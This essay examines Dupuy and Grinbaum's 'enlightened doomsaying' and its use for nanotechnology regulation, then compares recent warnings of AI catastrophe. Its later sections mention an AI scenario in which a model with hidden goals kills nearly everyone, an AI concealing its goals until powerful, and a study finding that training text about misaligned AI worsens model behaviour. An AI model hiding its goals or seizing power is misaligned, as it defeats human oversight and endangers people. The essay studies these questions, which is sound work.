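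Dupuy holds that the only way to learn what a truly complex system will do is to run it. That seems a reason to run it first on a small scale in a sealed laboratory. The argument is more worrying for systems that reproduce outside the laboratory, because a small trial may not show what they will do there and it may be impossible to recall them.

### Forecasts, scenarios and paralysis

The method starts from the claim that society is part of the system it is trying to predict. Announcing a prediction therefore changes what happens, as with traffic forecasts. For instance, politicians may restrict a technology because experts have called it dangerous.

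Forecasters ignore how a prediction can affect the outcome when they extend past trends as if society were a purely physical system. That does no harm when the prediction cannot affect the outcome, as with an eclipse. Planners who use the scenario method describe several possible futures that depend on what people decide, but they leave out how publishing the scenarios will affect those decisions. Dupuy and Grinbaum also complain that these planners confuse a future that is still undecided with one that is merely unknown.

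They support their claim with Breuer's theorem that an observer inside a system can never have full information about its state. They infer that a society cannot predict its own future with certainty. That is true, but nobody needs full information to make a useful forecast of next year's chip sales. The limit also applies to anyone looking for a fixed point in projected time, so it is no reason to prefer their method to forecasting.

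Dupuy and Grinbaum then describe two mental barriers that keep people from acting. They call one "aversion to not knowing" and illustrate it with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. As in Knight's example, urn A holds equal numbers of balls of two colours, here red and black, and urn B holds an unknown mix. A player chooses an urn, bets on a colour and draws a ball. With urn A, the chance of winning is one half. With urn B, a player who thinks the chance of red is *p* can bet on the likelier colour, and so expects to win with a probability of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, which is always at least one half. The player could also choose the colour by tossing a fair coin, which gives exactly one half whatever the mix. The player therefore has no reason to avoid urn B, but Ellsberg found that people, including the leading economists he surveyed, tend to prefer urn A.

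Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that people do not invent probabilities when they have no information or experience to base them on, and that they do nothing if that is an option. The experiment does not test whether people would do nothing, because everyone in it had to bet. For a shopper, doing nothing means leaving a new product on the shelf, but for a regulator it means letting companies sell it. Aversion to not knowing could therefore make the public more cautious about a new technology, as it perhaps did with genetically modified food in Europe.

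Dupuy had already described the other barrier, people's inability to believe in a catastrophe. The new evidence comes from the English researcher David Fleming, who collected examples of communities that seemed to admit a risk only to the extent that they thought solutions existed. If Fleming is right, warnings should come with a remedy, and making them more frightening may only make people deny the danger. Dupuy and Grinbaum partly accept this, saying that an irreparably catastrophic future paralyses people. They also mention, but do not discuss, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people dread a certain loss disproportionately more than a probable one. This finding would have suited their argument better than the urns, because their remedy is to treat the catastrophe as fixed.

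Some evidence suggests that disbelief was not the main obstacle with nanotechnology. *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009) reports on discussion groups in Britain and Portugal whose participants drew on old stories such as Pandora's box and talked readily about dangers, even catastrophe. They also felt that others were withholding information from them and that they had no power over what happened. Dupuy could answer that talking about a catastrophe is not the same as believing in it, but powerlessness explains inaction at least as well as disbelief does.

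### Ongoing normative assessment

Dupuy and Grinbaum's remedy is ongoing normative assessment, in which people continually revise a shared image of the future and the norms by which they judge it. They call it a practice rather than a principle, and it has a positive and a negative form.

In the positive form, people use research and public debate to find an image of the future that is "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to make them bring it about. The negative form is Dupuy's formula for doomsaying. It uses an image of a future repellent and credible enough to make people prevent it, and the catastrophe keeps its small non-zero weight.

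Both forms involve compromises. The image must be hopeful enough not to paralyse people, but not so rosy that they don't believe it. The assessors must wait until people will believe them, but speak while there is still time to change something.

The assessment has to be ongoing because people change their behaviour in response to each image of the future, and the image then needs revising. It is normative partly because of moral luck, since later generations will judge today's choices by how they turn out. The norms also change during the assessment. A town might at first judge a nanotube factory by the dust its workers breathe, then add a standard for water if researchers found fibres in the river.

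Dupuy and Grinbaum describe only one application, which comes from the London police. In March 2004 Sir John Stevens, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said that his officers had stopped terrorist attacks, that an attack would inevitably get through, and that his job was to make sure it didn't. Sixteen months later, suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network.

Stevens's remark makes sense in occurring time, though it sounds paradoxical. Even a small chance of failure adds up over many plots, so an officer can expect a failure eventually and still try to stop every plot. Stevens had the attitude that Dupuy and Grinbaum recommend, but he didn't get it from their method, and his example doesn't show how to carry the method out.

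Dupuy and Grinbaum address the method to everyone from a single scientist to "the whole of the informed society", and tell them never to stop thinking about the future. They do not say who decides when two groups find different images credible, how often anyone should revise the image, or what a regulator should do with it. In his workshop paper, Dupuy also allows for several fixed points but does not say how to choose among them. It is also unclear whether to use the positive or the negative image for a technology that is both promising and dangerous. A government might subsidise carbon nanotubes if it used the positive image and ban them if it used the negative one.

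The Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, discussed the method in a blog post, *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful*. The writer admits that she skipped straight to the conclusions, and she finds that the method "closely matches" what the institute already does. If such a group can adopt the method without changing anything, the method doesn't give much guidance.

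Two other contributors to the workshop, Vyvyan Howard and Wim de Jong, sketched a more definite procedure. Regulators would rank nanoparticles for attention by properties such as size, shape and whether they cause cancer. If a property was unknown, regulators would assume the worst until the manufacturer supplied data. Regulators could then act despite missing information, and manufacturers would have a reason to run the tests. The procedure cannot catch hazards that nobody has thought to list, which are the kind Dupuy worries about most, but regulators could start using it right away.

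### The method in Brussels and Paris

The workshop took place in Brussels on 1 and 2 March 2004. The organisers had invited Dupuy and circulated his paper, but he could not attend. They had asked the experts to consider only materials likely to appear within three to five years, which left little room for his argument.

The European Commission's report considers five options: doing nothing, declaring a moratorium, relying on voluntary measures, writing a new law for nanotechnology, and gradually adapting existing laws. It concludes that only the last is realistic. Several experts appealed to the precautionary principle, which Dupuy had called irrelevant in his paper. The experts' twelve recommendations include agreed names for nanoparticles, more toxicity studies and the containment of free particles, but not Dupuy's method.

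Dupuy had more influence over the French report that he wrote with Françoise Roure, a senior civil servant, in November 2004. Dupuy and Roure state that the risks of nanotechnology differ in kind from those of known technologies, and they link bottom-up engineering to the theory of self-organising systems. But they also call the development of nanotechnology inevitable and warn that falling behind could threaten France's sovereignty. They therefore treat the technology as the fixed part of the future, whereas Dupuy's method treats the catastrophe as fixed. Their most urgent recommendations are ordinary administrative ones, that ministries coordinate and that a single body be responsible for the policy.

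In a companion paper for a geoscience journal, Dupuy and Grinbaum applied the same method to abrupt climate change. Grinbaum returned to the mental barriers in *Cognitive Barriers in Perception of Nanotechnology* (2006). In *The Nanotechnological Golem* (2010), he argued that old legends about artificial men can help people think about new technologies. These papers develop the psychology and the storytelling more than the procedure.

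### The dispute over speculative ethics

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann served with Dupuy on a European expert group on converging technologies. In *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), he criticised ethicists who first suppose that a technology might become possible and then write as if it already existed and required a response. He argued that people's capacity for ethical concern is limited, and that imagined technologies draw it away from real ones.

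Nordmann considers it a mistake to go from treating a catastrophe as possible to treating it as fixed. Dupuy recommends this step, and he can reply that he takes it openly and for a reason. But people can imagine any number of catastrophes, and they cannot treat all of them as fixed. To choose among them, people have to compare their plausibility, and Dupuy's method includes no way to do this.

Dupuy and Grinbaum have a better defence of their diagnosis. They argue that the ideas behind a technology have effects whether or not anyone builds it, and they quote the expert group's report, for which Nordmann was rapporteur, on how productive the vision of convergence would be even if little of it came true.

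Nordmann's own proposals are close to this. In the second part of the report by Davies and colleagues, he and Arianna Ferrari urge ethicists to study what goes into nanotechnology, such as funding priorities and visions of the future, and not only its possible results. They credit Dupuy with noticing that bottom-up engineers want to use processes outside their immediate control. They say that even a moratorium on some research should be an option if nobody can reconcile this aim with ordinary safety testing. So Nordmann's criticism applies to the image of a catastrophic future, but not to Dupuy's account of the ideas behind the field.

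Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, agrees that visions of the future matter because they influence decisions now. He proposed "vision assessment", in which analysts spell out the factual claims and values in a vision, judge how well founded they are, and compare the vision with alternatives. Grunwald therefore wants people to examine several images of the future, rather than believe in one as Dupuy proposes. In a 2010 paper, he defended reflection on remote possibilities as exploratory philosophy, while accepting much of the criticism of speculative ethics.

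*Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies’ Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* (Patenaude, Legault and colleagues, 2014) cites Grunwald for the distinction between the scientific evidence that something is toxic and the value judgement about it. Dupuy and Grinbaum's image of the future has to be both credible and desirable, so when someone rejects it, it may be unclear whether they dispute the evidence or the goal. Dupuy could answer Grunwald by repeating his objection that people shown several futures assume they will get a safe one.

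France came close to trying the public deliberation that the method requires when it held a national debate on nanotechnology from October 2009 to February 2010. Protesters disrupted several of the meetings. Patenaude and colleagues report that the participants did not agree on whether health, safety and the environment were the only things that mattered. A shared image of the future would have required much more agreement.

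### What happened to nanotechnology

Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler of the kind Drexler imagined. The nanotechnology market also grew more slowly than promoters had forecast. *Towards a nanorisk appraisal framework* (Senjen and Hansen, 2011) cites an estimate that worldwide sales were $11.6 billion in 2009 and would pass $26 billion by 2015. Forecasts in the trillions count the full value of every product that contains some nanotechnology.

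The fear of toxicity had more evidence behind it. When researchers put long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, the effects resembled those of asbestos. Short nanotubes did not have these effects, and the results do not show that nanotubes have made people ill. The insurer Swiss Re had already raised the alarm because some nanotubes physically resemble asbestos fibres. So the best-supported fear came from comparison with a past disaster, although Dupuy and Grinbaum had argued that future catastrophes are singular events for which experience is no guide.

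Regulators concentrated on materials. Surber notes in *Too Enabling to Fail* (2023) that the European Union now regulates nanomaterials through an annex to REACH, its general law on chemicals. The 2004 workshop had favoured roughly this approach. The European market for nanomaterials was about 140,000 tonnes in 2021.

Some critics of this approach share Dupuy's view of uncertainty. In *Regulating Nanoparticles*, Strand and Kjølberg (2011) describe it as "filling in the regulatory gaps" and argue that it deals badly with uncertainty and ignorance. Senjen and Hansen add that more research will not settle the matter soon, because manufacturers often make tens of varieties of one material, and a particle's effects may depend on its size, shape and surface as well as its mass. But Strand and Kjølberg want regulation that is truly precautionary, whereas Dupuy wanted to replace the precautionary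 principle.

No regulator, company or research body appears to have documented any use of ongoing normative assessment. No one has built an assembler, so the lack of an assembler disaster is not evidence that the method works.

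## Warnings of AI catastrophe in the light of Dupuy's argument

Dupuy noticed warnings about intelligent machines early but said little about them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the leading American computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He wanted people to give up research on the most dangerous of these technologies. Dupuy cited him in the 2005 talk, along with the British astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humankind no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Dupuy did not challenge these odds, although he argued later in the talk that such threats do not fit the usual notions of probability. He then gave three reasons of his own, none involving robots, for thinking that the present way of life was doomed: the end of cheap fossil fuels, conflict in the regions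 that hold them, and climate change.

A year later, Dupuy (2006) came closer to AI in *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies*. He described engineers who take a complex structure, such as a network of artificial neurons, and explore what it can do. In his example, computer programs compete and the best ones reproduce more than the rest. After many rounds, the engineers have programs that work very well for reasons nobody understands. This also fits current language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and researchers then study to find out what they can do and why. But Dupuy was writing about NBIC convergence and did not predict an AI catastrophe.

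The same essay ends with a Talmudic story that Dupuy heard from the biophysicist Henri Atlan. The prophet Jeremiah makes an artificial man, a golem. The golem tells him that from now on, nobody who meets a stranger in the street will know whether God or Jeremiah made that person. Jeremiah asks how to repair the damage and, on the golem's advice, unmakes it. Jeremiah concludes that people should seek the knowledge needed to create a human being, but then refrain from creating one. Joy, by contrast, wanted to limit the search for knowledge itself.

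In *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy (2005) also denied that technology develops regardless of what people decide. He said that people are always free to set limits, but that past certain thresholds everything happens as if they were the puppets of their own creations. He did not say where the thresholds lie, which a regulator would need to know. He appears to have published little, if anything, on the AI systems of the 2020s.

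Grinbaum now specializes in AI ethics. He chairs the digital ethics committee at the CEA, a French public research body, and advises the European Commission. His April 2025 talk, *L’IA generative et la science … avec un peu d’éthique*, covers watermarks for AI-generated text, a checklist for rating a project's ethical readiness, and a three-hour course for ethics reviewers. The slides mention neither a fixed future nor a catastrophe. Slides are weak evidence of what someone believes, and he may have thought the doctrine out of place there. Still, Dupuy complained in 2006 that nine tenths of what he read on the ethics of nanotechnology confused ethics with managing risks, and Grinbaum's checklist looks more like that literature than like enlightened doomsaying.

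The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek applies Dupuy's theory by name, but to the environment. Žižek (2022), in *From catastrophe to apocalypse… and back*, recommends accepting ecological catastrophe as destiny and then acting to undo it. The essay also discusses links between brains and computers, but without using Dupuy's theory. On AI, Žižek (2025), in *Why We Remain Alive Also in a Dead Internet*, compares people to a cartoon cat that walks off a cliff and falls only when it looks down. The cat resembles the people Dupuy describes, who do not believe what they know, but Žižek explains the image with a distinction from Hegel.

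### Four kinds of warning

Dupuy's distinctions still help to sort other people's warnings about AI, though he never used them this way.

Many researchers express their fears as a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines P(doom) as a subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 0 per cent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). All these numbers belong to occurring time, the ordinary picture of a branching future, because any remaining probability goes to branches where people survive.

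Dupuy's interest in how people react to predictions points to an ambiguity in P(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone might put the risk at 30 per cent if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 5 per cent once they have reacted to the danger. That person could honestly give either number as their P(doom), so two people who agree on both estimates could still give different answers.

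*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is also a warning, but it takes the form of a story with two endings. An American company finds signs that its best AI has goals of its own, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and the company builds AI that it can control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

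Dupuy's complaint about scenarios applies here, because readers can assume that they will get the milder ending. But the fork also shows them a particular decision that somebody could try to influence, which a single fixed future cannot do. The American vice-president, JD Vance, who might have a part in such a decision, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their warning as a conditional in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, which a review in Arc describes as artificial minds better and faster than humans in many economically and strategically important fields. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to give such a mind the goals its makers intend, and they want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. Like the French traffic forecasts, their warning is meant to prevent what it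 describes.

The conditional also avoids Jonah's difficulty, because Yudkowsky and Soares will not have been wrong if governments agree to a halt and nobody dies. The drawback is that readers can accept the whole argument and still feel safe if they assume that nobody will build a superintelligence soon.

Critics often miss these distinctions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents *AI 2027* as a prediction for the next decade. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, saying that both the scenario and the book claim superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years. This treats both works as prophecies, although the scenario has two endings and the book's claim is conditional. The mistake is understandable, since Yudkowsky does expect disaster unless governments intervene.

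The best candidate for a warning that treats doom as settled is an essay Yudkowsky posted on 1 April 2022, announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, and proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to about one in five hundred counts as much as raising it from one third to one half, because both double the odds.

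But someone who tries to improve the odds of survival still thinks of the future as branching. Like Cochet, Yudkowsky gives doom nearly all of the weight, whereas Dupuy would give it almost none. These writers share Dupuy's hope that fear will make people act, but not his theory of time, so the term "enlightened doomsayer" fits any of them loosely at best.

A call for a ban fits the precautionary principle better. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement that Hinton and many others signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. The signatories treat the lack of proof of safety as a reason to hold back. Their demand goes further than French law, which asks only for proportionate measures, and is closer to Howard and de Jong's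 proposal that regulators assume the worst about a nanoparticle until the manufacturer supplies data.

Dupuy would have reason to doubt that the condition for lifting the ban could be met. He holds that people can learn what a truly complex system will do only by running it. If he is right, scientists can never agree beforehand that superintelligence is safe, and the ban would be permanent.

### Prophecies that feed the danger

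Some founders of the leading AI companies started them partly because they took the warnings seriously. In a 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, had been crucial to the decision to start the company.

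In Dupuy's terms, Altman took the technology as fixed and the outcome as open, much as Dupuy and Roure did in their 2004 report on nanotechnology. This view gives each developer a reason to build the technology first. Someone who took the catastrophe as fixed would have no such reason, since nobody gains by reaching it first.

This evidence has limits. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and AI was becoming so profitable that companies would probably have raced to develop it anyway. The warnings may have started the race a few years earlier, or only changed who took part.

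*The Economics of p(doom)* also reports that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have put the risk at roughly 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to develop AI. Dupuy could say that they do not believe what they know. But they may believe it fully and continue because they think a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped, or simply because they want the profits. These explanations call for different remedies. A more vivid image of the catastrophe might help with disbelief, but an executive who fears a rival needs an agreement that binds the rival too.

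Predictions about how AI will behave can also be self-fulfilling in a more literal way, because companies train models on text that includes them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this by training several language models on different amounts of such text. Models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, behaved worse in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Standard later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

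This loop can work even if nobody believes the prophecy. The models in the experiment were much smaller than the ones companies sell, so the size of the effect in commercial models is uncertain. The result is no reason to stop publishing warnings, because a company chooses its training text and can leave the warnings out or add enough examples of good behaviour to outweigh them.

There is also evidence that warnings prompt people to act against the danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticise the focus on extinction, trace its influence on politicians. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. A Californian bill in 2024 would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it.

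*Claims Journal* reported in November 2026 that several nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to block the development of more advanced models, citing warnings from the companies' own leaders. Later that month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the text released by his office. The warnings clearly reach people with influence, but a speech, a vetoed bill and a new lawsuit do not yet show that the warnings have made anyone safer.

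### The worst case and present harms

Jonas would put extinction first, however unlikely. Bareis and colleagues want people to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and governments build and use AI now. They say the neglected problems include the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They also take up Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics.

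Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, and some make the danger depend on machines becoming conscious. The reviewers are right to call this speculative, but an AI would not need to be conscious to pursue a harmful goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that it would be. The reviewers searched in September 2024, before *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. They left out blogs and books, although they note that most of the debate takes place there. They make a good case that much of the academic literature is weak, but this does not show that the danger is small.

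*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments for and against worrying about AI. Some speakers object that a theatrical focus on extinction draws attention away from concrete harms. Others think that nuclear war, climate change and engineered diseases are more credible threats. Two speakers hold that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom, because it would result from unknown mechanisms. Dupuy also rejects probabilities for such threats, but he concludes that people should take the catastrophe more seriously, while these speakers dismiss it. Neither conclusion follows from the lack of a probability alone. As Godard said, people still have to judge how plausible each path to disaster is.

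Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics of the existential risk narrative have made their case particularly in the popular media. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that such narratives crowd out concern about immediate harms. In three survey experiments, they showed different headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

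That is good evidence about public opinion, but it is less useful for judging what happens in a parliament or a research council, where time and money spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. Even there, present harms may get more attention than existential risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that existing rules deal separately with matters such as consumer safety, discrimination and privacy, and do not treat AI as an existential threat.

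An essay in Noema offers a compromise. It calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says researchers could reduce the risk at many checkpoints by working on tangible problems, so extinction need not be a global priority. Whether that is enough depends on whether there would be warning signs before a catastrophe. If AI systems cause small accidents before they can cause large ones, people who work on present harms will learn much of what they need. If AI resembles Dupuy's ecosystems, where the warning comes too late, somebody has to study the worst case in advance. This could happen if an AI hid its goals until it was powerful enough to act on them.

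### When the disaster does not come

A forecaster who names a date risks being proved wrong when that date passes. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one plausible course of events, but people will remember the year in its title better than that qualification. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for their prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. Events cannot refute this prediction unless somebody builds one, and if it came true, nobody would survive to confirm it.

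The Doomsday Clock has been a public warning for almost eighty years, but it has never included a date. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, first printed the clock on its cover in 1947. Midnight stands for the end of civilisation. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight because it looked right to her. The magazine's experts now set the time after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies, including AI.

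In *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, Defilippi (2021) presents the Doomsday Clock as a successful example of enlightened doomsaying because it shows catastrophe as a destiny that people can choose to push away. Since the clock covers AI, his chapter perhaps comes closest to applying Dupuy's doctrine to AI by name, though AI is a small part of the chapter.

The comparison works in that midnight always stays on the dial, as the catastrophe stays in Dupuy's future, and people can move away from it but not remove it. But because the hands move both ways, the clock could equally be measuring risk in occurring time. The *Bulletin* set it at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after tests of thermonuclear weapons, and at seventeen minutes in 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to reduce their strategic weapons. Moving the hands back probably made the clock more credible,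 since it showed that the experts would admit good news.

It is harder to show that the clock has made anyone act. In 1991 the *Bulletin* moved it after the treaty. In 2019 the *Bulletin* described a "new abnormal", which Defilippi explains as an extremely dangerous situation that does not seem to prompt a proportionate response. The clock also has little room left to move closer to midnight. It stood at 100 seconds to midnight in 2020, and in January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved it to 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been. People who have heard "almost midnight" for years may not notice the difference.

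People who relax after a long quiet period may be acting rationally. Dupuy has studied cases in which people have more reason to think a catastrophe is remote the closer they get to it. In an invented example, the chance of getting through *n* years without disaster is 1/*n*. Anyone who reaches year 10 has an even chance of reaching year 20, and anyone who reaches year 80 has an even chance of reaching year 160. Their confidence grows every year and is highest just before the disaster. To persuade them that the danger has risen, a forecaster has to point to something that has changed, such as a new weapon or an AI system that can do what earlier ones could not.
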